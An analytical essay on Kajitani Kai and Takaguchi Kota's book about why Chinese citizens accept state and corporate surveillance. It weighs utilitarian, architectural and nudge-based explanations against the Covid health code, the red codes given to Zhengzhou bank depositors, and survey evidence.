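# Kajitani Kai on surveillance in China and the democracies: utilitarianism, architecture and nudges

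## The book and the ideas it draws on

Kajitani Kai and Takaguchi Kota's *幸福な監視国家・中国* ("China, the Happy Surveillance State") is about why people in China accept, and often welcome, being closely watched by the government and large technology companies. Kajitani is an economist at Kobe University, and Takaguchi is a journalist who reports on China. NHK Publishing released the book in August 2019 as a *shinsho*, the small, cheap paperback in which Japanese academics and reporters write for the general public. The book starts from the apparent oddity that hardly anyone in China seems to mind the surveillance, even though the state under Xi Jinping has completed a national camera network and can listen in on communications, and the government and big companies between them hold personal details and records of behaviour for the whole population.

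The first chapter is about whether China is a utopia or a dystopia. Later chapters cover how Chinese internet companies came to control so much data, the "well-mannered society" that has appeared in China, fading enthusiasm for democracy, and what "public" and "private" mean in China.

Kajitani studied public finance at Renmin University in Beijing from 1996 to 1998 and has written a good deal on the Chinese economy, but he borrows freely from European political theory. This borrowing caught the attention of Uno Shigeki, a historian of Western political thought at the University of Tokyo, who commented favourably on the book when it placed in the annual *shinsho* award of the magazine Chuo Koron. The two later published a conversation about the pandemic, *コロナ禍で問い直される「国家」と「個人」* ("The 'state' and the 'individual' in question under Covid") (Uno and Kajitani, 2020), in which Uno said how interesting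 it was to see "civil society" and "general will" applied to China. Takaguchi's strength is reporting. For a later book on China's digital Covid controls, he was in Shenzhen four weeks after Beijing acknowledged the outbreak. Asahi Research Center's *「中国报」（中国リポート 第十二号）* (2022) highlights his account of a McDonald's there that let nobody in, took orders by phone and left the food on a table at the door.

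The book came out soon after a heated debate in Japan about domestic surveillance. In *21世紀の監視社会論* ("Theories of the surveillance society in the 21st century"), the sociologist of information Tabata Akeo (2026) counted articles in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that used the phrase "surveillance society". There were 16 in 2016, then more than 100 by July 2017, most of them about a new law against criminal conspiracy. Tabata notes that Japanese writing of this kind mostly criticizes public authorities and hardly ever praises surveillance, so a book with "happy" in its title was bound to stand out.

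### Why not Orwell

Most outsiders' picture of Chinese surveillance comes from George Orwell's novel *1984*. Its hero, Winston Smith, works at the Ministry of Truth rewriting historical records. The authorities watch him through screens on the walls, and posters read "Big Brother is watching you". When he starts a forbidden diary, they arrest and torture him until he becomes obedient. Tabata notes that the book returned to the bestseller lists after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 and again around Donald Trump's first election.

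Scholars of China use it as well. The Taiwanese political scientist Wang Hsin-Hsien (2018), in *科技威權主義* ("Technological authoritarianism"), describes a party-state that claims to be weaving a safety net for society but is throwing a dragnet over it, so that people enjoy convenience while a more advanced Big Brother watches them. Wang acknowledges the convenience but treats it as cover for surveillance.

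Kajitani and Takaguchi treat it as the explanation. A Chinese payment app produces data as a by-product of giving its user a quick way to pay, whereas Orwell's telescreen gives Winston nothing he wants. In a later essay, *コロナ禍への監視国家中国と国民の対応* ("Surveillance-state China and its people's response to Covid"), Kajitani (2021) restated the thesis that the Chinese system uses big data to give citizens convenience and economic gain, uses the same information to keep society stable and orderly, and so joins paternalism to utilitarianism. In the conversation with Uno, he gave a further reason for dropping the comparison with *1984*, which makes surveillance seem like a relic of Cold War terror even though the technology is also spreading in Japan and the West.

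Orwell is more useful here than this suggests. Kajitani's own essay describes repression like that in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The authorities punished Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, for "spreading rumours" after he warned of a new pneumonia, and they detained two citizen journalists in February 2020. The thesis is better read as a claim about the everyday experience of most people, whom the apps affect far more often than the police do.

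Some readers thought the book was too lenient on Beijing. Suzuki Ken, reviewing it in the journal *Gendai Chugoku* in 2020, gave it some credit for insisting that citizens must control the technology and for condemning the camps in Xinjiang, where the state has interned Uyghurs. But by Kajitani's account, Suzuki ended by accusing its authors of endorsing a dictatorship's surveillance. Kajitani answered with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between judging a society against an ideal and asking whether actual injustices in it are growing or shrinking. He argued that Suzuki was doing the former, and so refused in advance to talk to a country that failed the test. Kajitani may be right about Suzuki's starting point, but his answer does not really address the complaint, which was about the book's effect. A reader can compare injustices as carefully as Sen would like and still think that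 "happy" is the wrong word to lead with.

### Utilitarianism and paternalism

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most total well-being. Jeremy Bentham gave it its classic form in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wanted the legislator to estimate the pleasures and pains an act would bring each person it affects, weigh them by intensity, duration and likelihood, and add them up. In this calculation everyone's happiness counts equally, and other things matter only as means to happiness.

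Suppose that street cameras in a district of 10,000 people reduce burglaries, which is worth 1.5 units of well-being to each resident, and that being filmed takes 1 unit from each. The gains total 15,000 and the losses 10,000, so the utilitarian calculation supports installing the cameras. Now suppose that the cameras bother hardly anyone except 100 people whom the police repeatedly stop because of them, and who lose 50 units each. The losses fall to 5,000, which strengthens the case for the cameras even though a small group bears the harm for everyone else's safety. Critics have long raised this objection to utilitarianism, and it applies especially to privacy, because the calculation counts a loss of privacy like any other loss and doesn't treat privacy as a right.

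Bentham also designed the Panopticon, a prison with a ring of cells around a central tower. A guard in the tower could see every inmate without being seen. Since prisoners could never tell whether anyone was watching, they would learn to behave as if someone always was.

The book's thesis uses the word "utilitarian" loosely. Someone who likes the cameras because they make her own street safer is acting out of self-interest. She is a utilitarian only if she would still accept them when they raised total welfare but left her worse off. Kajitani's phrase for the Chinese attitude, "a kind of utilitarian idea" that puts social convenience and security ahead of personal privacy, covers both motives. Widespread acceptance of surveillance does not show which motive people have, though the self-interested would stop accepting it as soon as it left them worse off.

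Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A seat belt law for drivers is the standard example, since it mainly protects the person it restricts. Utilitarians need not be paternalists. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, partly because people generally know their own interests better than officials do. Kajitani says that China has joined the two doctrines. That combination depends on a government believing, rightly or not, that its data show what is good for people better than their own choices do.

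Kajitani's main example of utilitarianism combined with paternalism is China's response to Covid in 2020, when the state sealed off Wuhan, quickly built isolation hospitals, and used phone location data to find and quarantine people at risk. The example illustrates utilitarianism well but paternalism less well, because quarantine mostly protects other people, and Mill could have agreed to much of it.

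### Lessig's four regulators, and the nudge

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that four things constrain a person's behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Law works through the threat of a penalty, social norms through other people's disapproval, and the market through price. Architecture is the physical or software design of a setting, which makes some acts easy and others hard or impossible. On the internet this design is the program code, hence the book's slogan that code is law.

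Lessig himself uses the example of seat belts. A government that wants more people to buckle up can fine those who don't, pay for advertisements that make going without look stupid, or subsidise insurance for drivers who comply. It can also require cars that won't start until the belt is fastened. These methods all have the same aim, but the last feels quite different to the driver. A fine comes after the offence, and only if a police officer notices and writes a ticket, whereas the ignition lock acts beforehand and needs no officer. It works even on drivers who have never heard of the rule, and it gives them no chance to break the rule and argue their case before a judge.

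Lessig worried that when a government regulates through design, people may see the result as simply how cars or websites are, and never ask who decided it. In Japan, the critic Azuma Hiroki took up a similar idea in 2002 and 2003. He distinguished power that trains the mind, as the Panopticon does, from "environmental-management power". Tabata explains the latter as steering people by means such as Lessig's architecture, without acting on their minds. Kajitani's 2019 work on China uses "architecture" in much this way.

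A gentler idea comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people in a predictable direction without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. In their best-known example, a school cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake further back, and more children take fruit, though the cake is still available at the same price. Thaler and Sunstein call their programme "libertarian paternalism" because the planner wants the children to eat better but still lets them choose cake. They add that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment, and that officials should be willing to defend it in public.

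Nudges overlap with architecture in Lessig's sense, but architecture can remove an option, whereas a nudge leaves every option open and easy to take. Moving the fruit is both a nudge and a small piece of architecture, while a letter telling late taxpayers that most of their neighbours have already paid is a nudge that works through norms. People often confuse nudges with architecture, partly because Thaler and Sunstein call the arranging of options "choice architecture".

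If a phone app shares its user's location by default and one tap turns sharing off, that is a nudge. If the app won't open until the user shares her location, she can't use it unobserved. If the switch exists but is six menus deep, the design fails Thaler and Sunstein's own test, because the push is no longer easy to avoid. A designer can move from the first version to the last in one software update, with no new law and no announcement. Defences of nudging that rest on the freedom to opt out cover only the first version, so it matters which kind of design a surveillance system actually uses.

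### The public sphere and civil society

Kajitani draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to discuss how citizens might push back against being steered from above. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) describes how private people in eighteenth-century Europe began to come together as a public in coffee houses, salons and newspapers and argue about matters of common concern. In principle, arguments were judged on their quality regardless of the speaker's rank, and rulers found that they had to justify themselves to the resulting public opinion. In practice, as critics have long pointed out, the participants were mostly men with property. Kajitani's term 市民的公共性 (the civic public sphere), the usual Japanese rendering of Habermas's German phrase, means the process by which citizens debate common matters and so constrain parliament and government.

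In the district with the cameras, a utilitarian planner needs to know how much the residents would gain or lose, and could in principle infer that from their behaviour without speaking to them. In a public sphere, the residents hold a meeting, the local paper prints angry letters, someone brings up the hundred people whom the police keep stopping, and the council has to answer before it votes. Some residents will change their minds during this process, and data about what they wanted beforehand could not have captured that change.

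Habermas's later work ties this process to "civil society". In the 1820s, Hegel used the term for the sphere between the family and the state in which individuals pursue their private interests, above all through the market. The newer sense excludes the market. The historian Viren Murthy (2012), in *The Strange Fate of Marxist Civil Society Discourse in Japan and China*, dates part of the change to the fall of the Soviet bloc, after which scholars in China and elsewhere began to use the term for a realm of political practice separate from the state. In the conversation with Uno, Kajitani uses the definition common since Habermas, in which civil society is a "third sphere" distinct from both government and profit-making business. He treats the activity of independent groups such as NGOs as one measure of its maturity. By this definition, civil society includes a parents' group that campaigns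 against cameras in classrooms but not the company that sells them.

The older sense persists in the book's scholarly counterpart, Kajitani (2019). *“Surveillance Socialization” of China and the Role of Civil Society*, published in the annals of Japan's Society for the History of Social Thought, covers much of the same ground for specialists. Kajitani observes that participants in Western debate have largely given up on stopping surveillance technology and now discuss how civil society can keep a check on those who use it. There is little hope of citizens doing that in China, where power is concentrating in the Communist Party and in Xi. Kajitani then asks whether Chinese surveillance must therefore be a horror entirely foreign to the West, and answers that a clear line is hard to draw because the acceptance behind it is utilitarian.

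Kajitani warns there that writers on China mean different things by "civil society" depending on their politics. In the paper he describes it as founded on the pursuit of private interest, which is much closer to Hegel's meaning than to the third sphere of NGOs. Given that definition, the paper's hardest question becomes how people who each pursue their own interests, and whom the economy encourages to do so, could form a public at all.

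## How surveillance governs through benefit and design

People who each pursue their own interests without forming a public still need something to keep order among them, and Kajitani argues that data and design can do this. He calls this the algorithmic public sphere (アルゴリズム的公共性), meaning rule by inferring people's wants from their data and designing their surroundings accordingly, without debate.

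### From convenience to control

As Kajitani explained in Uno and Kajitani, the process starts when people let a company or government office record what they do in return for a benefit, such as quick payment or a street with fewer thieves. The records reveal their habits, thinking and desires, often in more detail than they could give in an interview.

Someone then picks a goal, such as Kajitani's examples of better public order and greater wealth, which hardly anybody opposes. Designers adjust the architecture in fine detail to serve that goal, and people start doing what the designers consider desirable without realising it. The designers steer a growing range of behaviour this way. Uno added that the outcome might even be the best available, though the people living in it would not realise how controlled they were.

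Traffic in Hangzhou is a harmless example. Since 2016 the technology company Alibaba has run a system there called City Brain, which uses camera footage to time traffic lights. A driver supplies data just by driving past the cameras, and she takes the road the system favours because its lights are green. She gets home sooner and has nothing to complain about. But a city could use the same cameras and lights to keep cars away from a particular square on a particular day.

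This is a stronger argument than the usual case for planning. A utilitarian planner in Bentham's day had to guess what people wanted and impose one rule on all of them. With data, a planner can guess better and treat each person differently. Tabata describes a Japanese proposal of this kind, Miyata Hiroaki's *データ立国論* ("Building a nation on data"), which changes Bentham's greatest happiness of the greatest number to the greatest happiness of the greatest "diversity". Tabata thinks it comes close to a "good surveillance society". The argument also doesn't depend on fear. Tabata quotes the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that people in an information society feel free rather than watched, and that domination is complete once freedom and surveillance become one.

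The step from wants to goals is the weakest. Location records can show that people avoid a dark street, but somebody still has to decide how much privacy the city should give up to make the street safer.

Kajitani's claim that people accept the bargain is also in tension with his claim that they don't notice the steering. A person can only accept what she knows about. She may well agree to hand over data for convenience without knowing what the designers do with it afterwards, and in that case her contentment is evidence only about the convenience.

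### The two diagrams

Kajitani himself worries about who judges the goals, and he explained this to Uno with two diagrams from the book. Both contain the same three parts. The first is the life-world, or daily life, in which people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide quickly. The second is a system of instrumental rationality, which chooses the best means to a given goal and includes algorithms. The third is a system of meta-rationality, which considers whether the goals themselves are right and includes parliament, government and the NGOs that argue with them.

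One diagram shows a democracy in which citizens still have a check on the technology. The other has the same parts and shows how the relations between them change when rule by algorithm expands.

| Relation | Citizens keep a check | Rule by algorithm has swollen |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens and lawmakers | Public opinion constrains lawmakers, who make general rules for everyone | General rules remain, but democracy is a form |
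| Citizens and algorithms | Citizens supply data, and the system sorts them into groups and offers personalised services | The same exchange, but algorithms and architecture now work as law in substance |
| Lawmakers and algorithms | Laws limit the algorithms, which give government tools for efficient rule | Lawmakers supply formal legitimacy, and real control lies with the algorithmic system |

The first two rows show the two public spheres, in which citizens relate to lawmakers (the civic one) and to the system that holds their data (the algorithmic one). Kajitani's example of a limiting law is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. He calls the situation in the middle column a harmony between the civic public sphere and algorithms.

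A station gate can show roughly what "law in substance" means. Suppose a statute lets anyone with a ticket board a train, but the gate opens only for passengers whom an algorithm has cleared. The statute hasn't been repealed and voters can still elect whoever they like, but who travels depends on the gate. The algorithm also assesses each passenger individually. Two neighbours can read a general rule and see whether an official has applied it to them equally, but they can't easily do that when each faces a different, unpublished calculation.

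Kajitani names no source for the two rationalities in the conversation. They probably come from Keith Stanovich, a Canadian cognitive psychologist whose vocabulary is very similar, but this is a guess. Stanovich's *Decision Making and Rationality in the Modern World* (2010) came out in Japanese in 2017, two years before Kajitani and Takaguchi's book. Hasegawa Etsuhiro (2019), in a notice of the translation for the philosophy journal *Hosei Tetsugaku*, pointed out that Stanovich wrote it as a textbook for psychology students but that its disputes about rationality concern the model of human nature itself. Stanovich distinguishes a thin kind of rationality, which takes a person's desires as given and asks how well she satisfies them, from a broader kind that evaluates the desires too. A smoker who finds the cheapest cigarettes is rational in the thin sense. If she wishes she didn't want to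 smoke, and acts on that wish, she is exercising the broader kind.

"Life-world" and "system" plainly come from Habermas, who argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that markets and bureaucracies were taking over areas of life in which people ought to reach agreement by talking. Kajitani makes an important change to the life-world by having people follow rules of thumb instead of giving each other reasons, and by moving the reasoning about goals into institutions. This makes ordinary people seem rather more in need of steering than Habermas thought. A defender of civic debate could fairly object that the diagrams leave too much reasoning out of everyday life from the start, since people at a bus stop or in a pharmacy queue argue all the time about whether a rule is fair.

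### The Covid health code

Kajitani treats China's health code as the typical case of this kind of rule. According to Uno and Kajitani, it combined phone location data and the big companies' payment apps, Alipay and WeChat Pay, with public transport records and information from hospital visits. The system used these to give each person a colour showing her risk of having the virus. Green let her go about as normal. If she might have caught it, the code turned yellow or red, depending on the degree of risk, and she could not enter restaurants, trains and many other places. In Hangzhou, where the code first appeared in February 2020, yellow meant a week at home and red meant two weeks of quarantine.

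The code had a real benefit, because it could confine far fewer people than a lockdown. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million have met an infected person. A lockdown confines the whole million. If the code finds all 1,000 and wrongly flags ten others for each of them, it confines 11,000 people and leaves 989,000 free to work and shop. Kajitani reported that Japanese people working in China unanimously told him they felt much safer there than they would in Japan, and that many people considered the code good for business. Uno took this to mean that the demand came from the citizens themselves.

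The health code app was not a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because a red code took options away. People could not easily avoid the system either, since anyone who refused to use it would be shut out of the same places as someone with a red code. It was architecture in Lessig's sense, though it also relied on law, because it needed guards at the doors and quarantine orders to enforce it. A nudge version could have shown the colour only to the app's user, with advice to stay at home, and left the decision to her. That would have respected her freedom more but probably stopped fewer infections.

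The code also fits badly with the claim that people don't notice the steering. People noticed when a guard turned them away from a restaurant, but they often didn't know why their code had changed. Paul Mozur, Raymond Zhong and Aaron Krolik (2020), in the New York Times article *In Coronavirus Fight, China Gives Citizens a Color Code, With Red Flags*, reported that neither the company nor officials had explained in detail how the system classified people. They also analysed the software and found that it appeared to share data with the police. People could therefore see the restriction but not the rule behind it, which is nearly the reverse of the traffic lights.

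The evidence on whether such systems keep expanding is mixed. Officials are tempted to extend a system that works, but they don't always succeed. In May 2020 Hangzhou's health commission proposed a permanent version of the health code. It would have given each person a health score that rose with exercise and sleep and fell with smoking and drinking. This paternalistic scheme was the kind of expansion Kajitani describes, but many people objected online and the city did not introduce it. In December 2022 China dropped the health code for most purposes when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy.

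### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. Depositors from around the country planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, that June to demand their money. Many found their health codes had turned red, though nothing connected them with an infection.

After an outcry, the city's discipline inspection commission investigated and announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and scanned a code there, and the other 871 had scanned one remotely. The commission punished five officials, and the most senior of them, Feng Xianbin, lost his posts.

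The officials used the same app, colours and guards for a different purpose, without new cameras or a new law. The guards presumably believed that they were protecting other travellers from a virus. People had accepted the code because it protected their health, and that acceptance let officials use it to stop a protest. Few would have accepted this use if the officials had proposed it openly.

Those responsible faced some constraint, since a party body punished them. But it did so after the story had spread, and it treated the matter as misconduct by individuals and left the system in place. The episode fits the order-keeping half of Kajitani's happy surveillance state. It also shows the limits of design, because depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch on 10 July, where men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away.

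### Do people really accept the bargain?

Kajitani wrote in 2019 that most people in China had accepted the surveillance society. The best-known survey, in Genia Kostka's *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), supports him. Kostka asked 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit, a collection of schemes in which companies and governments rate or blacklist people and firms for trustworthiness. 80% approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among older people and among richer, better educated and urban ones, some of whom one might have expected to worry most about privacy. Kostka's explanation, much like Kajitani's, is that respondents saw the schemes more as a way to improve their lives and make others behave honestly than as surveillance.

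People in a one-party state may not tell a survey what they think. Researchers test this with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and give one group, say, three harmless statements. The other group gets the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so they don't reveal their answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that 60% agree with the sensitive statement. If 90% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 30% of respondents seem to be hiding their views.

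Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four of these experiments online for *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*. Support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower in the lists than under direct questioning, a larger gap than earlier researchers had assumed. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that support fell from over 90% under direct questioning to between 50% and 70% in the lists. They consider the lower figures an upper limit, because a list may not remove all fear.

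These experiments were about the party and the government, and people may be franker about payment apps and credit scores. Subtracting 25 points from Kostka's 80% approval would still leave a majority, although nobody has shown that this is the right correction. List experiments are also imprecise, partly because some respondents count carelessly. They give good reason to doubt that only 1% disapproved, but much weaker reason to think that most Chinese people secretly oppose surveillance.

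Ignorance may be a bigger problem for the thesis than fear. For *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao ran an experiment with 750 college students in three Chinese regions. Telling students about the system's potential for repression significantly reduced their support, while telling others that it helped to maintain social order did not increase theirs. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more favourable to it. Approval can therefore be sincere and still depend on hearing about the system's benefits but not its potential for repression. Students aren't typical of the country, but they are among the educated, urban people who approved most strongly in Kostka's survey.

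It is also unclear that acceptance has much to do with utilitarianism. Fu Chunye, Lü Xiaokang and Zhang Yarui (2022), in *公共政策中助推策略的伦理争议* ("Ethical disputes over nudging in public policy"), discuss a survey by Sunstein and others in which Chinese respondents were enthusiastic about nudges in every policy area. They suggest that people may trust the government and so favour most of what it does, or may be so used to heavier paternalism that a nudge seems mild. Neither explanation involves adding up people's welfare. Kajitani came to think that effectiveness was not enough, and wrote in 2021 that whether a society adopts such controls depends decisively on whether people recognise them as valid.

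### The autonomy objection

Even if people were fully informed and approved, many liberal philosophers would object that steering them through design bypasses their autonomy, meaning their control over their own judgments and decisions. Fu and colleagues trace this objection through several Western critics. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that defining a nudge by the better decisions it produces is misleading, because it distracts from how the nudge produces them. A nudge often works through a mental habit and gives people no reason they could weigh, whereas with a ban or a fine they at least know that the government is pushing them.

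Critics also doubt that the planner knows what is better. Behavioural economists justify nudges by showing that people make systematic mistakes. But if people often choose wrongly, it is hard to infer their real preferences from their choices, and the planner ends up substituting his own. This objection applies to Kajitani's account, where designers learn what people want from records of what they do. If a man orders fried chicken at midnight four times a week, for example, designers can't tell from the records whether he wants to keep doing it or would like to stop.

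Some critics cited by Fu and colleagues worry that, over the longer term, people who never have to correct their own errors become worse at deciding. Kajitani made a similar point to Uno: if an algorithm decides the best course and everyone follows it, people would find it extremely hard to gain experience by trial and error.

Thaler and Sunstein's main reply is that steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and governments have always shaped choices, so it makes more sense to ask which way they should steer. This argument works well for cafeterias and for traffic lights, which a city must time somehow. It is much less persuasive for a system that nobody had to build, such as one that links residents' payment records to their train journeys.

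Another reply is that officials can tell people about the nudge. The evidence Fu and colleagues collect is fairly encouraging for defaults, the options that apply unless a person changes them. Hendrik Bruns and others used a default to raise contributions toward cutting carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures weakened the default's effect. Disclosure did weaken a nudge that worked by telling people what the majority had chosen.

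Personal data make it harder to nudge people openly. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for steering that a system keeps updating for each person. Every diner in the cafeteria sees the same fruit on the same shelf, and anyone can point out that somebody has moved the cake. If each diner had a private shelf that rearranged itself according to what she bought yesterday, she wouldn't learn much from a notice on the wall. She could also lose a good deal of money and social contact by leaving such a system. Even an easy way out doesn't always convince people that a choice is voluntary. In one study that Fu and colleagues cite, participants judged that a man enrolled as an organ donor by default had acted no more voluntarily than one compelled by the state.

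Thaler and Sunstein's demand for a public defence is another safeguard. The Zhengzhou officials could hardly have defended the red codes, and they did not try until the commission investigated. The safeguard depends on someone being able to demand a defence before the restrictions take effect.

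## Whether citizens can control surveillance

The standard liberal answer is that citizens should demand that defence. In the civic public sphere, they would debate which decisions to leave to an algorithm and which data a government or company may hold. Kajitani accepts this as the ideal of modern society, but he told Uno in 2020 that he was not very optimistic. China seemed to him to be on the offensive, while Europe and America had adopted some of the same technology and could only try to hold it back.

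One of his reasons is that the limit is hard to set. Anyone who calls it dangerous to give the government unlimited data has to say how much would be safe, and whether they accept the extra infections that may follow from withholding the rest. Kajitani concluded that critics need some positive value to set against surveillance, because finding it vaguely creepy is not enough. But this difficulty arises in any debate about safety, and parliaments set speed limits without agreeing on how to weigh lives against driving time. His more serious doubt is about who would take part in the debate.

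### Too little in between, or too much

According to Uno, scholars of Europe and America expect local self-government and similar bodies to connect the individual with the state, and expect public debate to form there. Officials can ignore one resident who objects to a camera more easily than a tenants' union with a lawyer. In *現代中国における「市民社会」論の展開* ("The development of 'civil society' theory in contemporary China"), Ishii Tomoaki (2019) recalls how trade unions, Catholic groups and citizens' forums in Eastern Europe built up power from below and resisted one-party rule. In China such bodies have traditionally been weak, and technology now connects the state to the individual directly.

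Satomasa Meigo (2024), in *中国における情報メディアの展開と社会統制様式の変容* ("The Development of Information Media and the Transformation of Social Control Style in China"), describes how the authorities moved from managing people by urban "community" to managing them by a smaller "grid" and now, with the help of social credit, increasingly as individuals. This management is not entirely direct, since during Covid people still had to staff the gate of each housing estate, and residents' committees did much of this work. But these committees answer to the officials above them, so they are little use to a resident who wants to object.

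Uno thinks Japan has the opposite problem, with too many bodies between the government and the individual. In 2020 the government decided to give everyone 100,000 yen and sent the money to the municipalities, which paid it into the account of each head of household. It also sent two cloth masks to each household, and some areas were still waiting for theirs on 3 June. Taiwan linked its masks to individual accounts and could see at once who had not received any. Kajitani traces the Japanese arrangement to a household register that the modern state took over from the older family system. This arrangement slows down relief but also makes surveillance harder. Clumsy administration therefore protects some of Japan's privacy, and a government that modernised its records could remove that protection unintentionally.

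Strong intermediate bodies do not necessarily protect anyone's freedom either. Japan declared a state of emergency for Tokyo and six other prefectures on 7 April 2020 and extended it to the whole country on 16 April, as Asakura Koichi recounts in *エマージングウィルスの時代のために* ("For the age of emerging viruses"). The government mostly asked people to restrain themselves, and some citizens began enforcing the request themselves. These "self-restraint police" (自粛警察) ganged up on restaurants and pachinko parlours that stayed open, and other people harassed drivers with number plates from outside the prefecture.

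Nobody ordered them to do this, so by the usual definition it was civil society at work. Kajitani agreed in one sense, but was troubled by its hostility to outsiders. He distinguishes groups that grow out of an inherited community, with a village mentality, from groups that people join out of interest or reasoned agreement, such as NGOs. Japan has both, but he thinks the first kind has more real influence, and he doubts that the second could lead a reasoned national debate about how far surveillance technology should go. Mill similarly warned in *On Liberty* that society can tyrannise over people without help from officials.

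Tsuji Chisako and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in a memorandum on intermediate organisations in the information society, *情報化社会における中間組織と公共性，そして制度に関する覚え書き*. They looked at how their own workplaces handled Covid and concluded that the pandemic had exposed organisations that were already failing. They still think democracy in a large society needs such organisations to help different institutions communicate. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how a closed group becomes an open one.

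### Responsive government without debate

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, argues that a government may be able to find out what people want without any of these bodies. In 1989 he believed that communist states were failing because their planners could not process enough information to run a complex society, whereas the West could rely on prices, elections and free speech. Gardels (2022), in *China’s Inclusive Authoritarianism*, argues that digital links have since filled this gap for China while splitting Western societies into tribes.

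He relies on Dimitar Gueorguiev, who has written a book on participation without democracy in China. Gueorguiev points out that the technology that makes it nearly impossible for protesters to organise also lets the state run polls, collect complaints and forecast what people will do. The party can use complaints about corruption both to carry out a political purge and to catch officials who steal. Gardels adds that the public can watch officials and companies from below, which he calls "sousveillance". He also quotes George Yeo, a former foreign minister of Singapore, who told him that news of local conditions used to deteriorate as it passed through too many layers on its way to China's rulers. Yeo sees bypassing these layers as an achievement, while Uno regards the lack of intermediate layers as China's weakness.

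This is a good argument that an unelected government can be responsive, but a much weaker one that citizens control anything. Officials who receive 10,000 complaints about potholes may well mend the roads, but the complainants can't make them do it. Complainants also can't raise a question the officials would rather not hear, such as how long the police may keep their names.

More data would not have helped in Wuhan either, because Li Wenliang's warning was accurate and the authorities punished him for it. Gardels accepts that the system will fail if repression displaces adaptation, and thinks Xi's "over-suppression" may cause this. This is a large concession, because nobody outside the party in China has the power to restore the balance between the two.

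### "Citizen" against "people"

Kajitani thinks Covid intensified a conflict in China between two ideas of the public. Citizens (市民) are individuals who argue with their government and claim rights against it. The people (人民) are a collective in whose name the party rules, and Mao used the term mainly for peasants and workers. After Li's death in February 2020, human rights lawyers and well-known professors, including Zhang Qianfan and Xu Zhangrun, published an open letter calling for free speech. According to Kajitani, they blamed the spread of the disease on the denial of "the people's right to know", so even critics speaking as citizens appealed to the people. Once the controls began to work, such criticism faded and the government's talk of a "people's war" against the virus replaced it.

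Wang Hui of Tsinghua University was the best-known intellectual to take up that phrase. He is the leading figure of the New Left, a group of Chinese thinkers who criticise both capitalism and Western liberalism, and he rejects the idea that general elections are the only model of democracy. A sympathetic account by the research institute Tricontinental (2024) quotes his view that no form of democracy survives without "political dynamism". For Wang Hui, this dynamism comes from Mao's "mass line", in which the party gathers people's scattered ideas, turns them into a policy and takes that policy back to the people.

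In *The Revolutionary Personality and the Philosophy of Victory*, an essay for Lenin's 150th birthday, Wang Hui (2020) applied this tradition to Covid. Peasants in Mao's people's war became a political force by fighting, carrying out land reform and forming unions and local governments. Wang Hui saw some of the same energy in 2020, when more than 40,000 medical workers went to Wuhan from other provinces and families and workplaces organised their own defences. He thought Western critics who attributed China's success to totalitarianism had missed this. Hane Jiro made a similar argument in Japan. He called the campaign a victory of science, dismissed Japan's tracing of infection clusters as fortune-telling, and mocked his country's long search for the "citizen".

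Wang Hui's essay is more guarded than the unreserved praise Kajitani takes it for. Wang Hui wrote that local officials had suppressed public opinion and slowed the response. He also wrote that the campaign aimed to stop the virus "and not to generate new political subjects", and he asked whether its energy could ever become more than a tool of mobilisation. David Ownby, who translated the essay, found that it had "next to nothing to do with the pandemic". Kajitani complains that Wang Hui uses the word "people" without the challenge to capitalism that it carried for Mao, which Wang Hui had already partly admitted.

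His claim that people's lives and daily needs came before the growth of capital during the emergency is easier to dispute. China paid almost no direct compensation, while Japan, the United States and other large economies paid cash to households and compensated businesses that had to close. In *政治制度と「文化」* ("Political institutions and 'culture'"), an essay for the magazine *Gunzo* in November 2021, Kajitani writes that the Chinese government preferred to offer companies cheap loans and invest in 5G networks, data centres and AI. He calls this approach "neoliberal" because it put efficiency ahead of relief for people who had lost their income.

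The official urban unemployment rate reached 6.2% in February 2020, the highest since the government began publishing it. Kajitani considers the real figure far higher. He cites a June 2020 weekly report by the Chinese arm of the Japanese bank MUFG, according to which 70 to 80 million people in the cities were out of work in March, about 20% of the workforce. More than 70% of them were rural migrants, who have the weakest safety net. In *Gunzo* he attributes the same figures to "various estimates", but the bank's report is the only source he names in either essay.

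The difference may arise because the official survey largely missed migrants who had gone home to their villages. If 75 million jobless people are 20% of the urban workforce, that workforce is about 375 million, and 6.2% of it is about 23 million. The gap of roughly 52 million is very close to the number of jobless migrants in the bank's estimate (70% of 75 million). This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two rates are for different months and the bank's estimate is loose.

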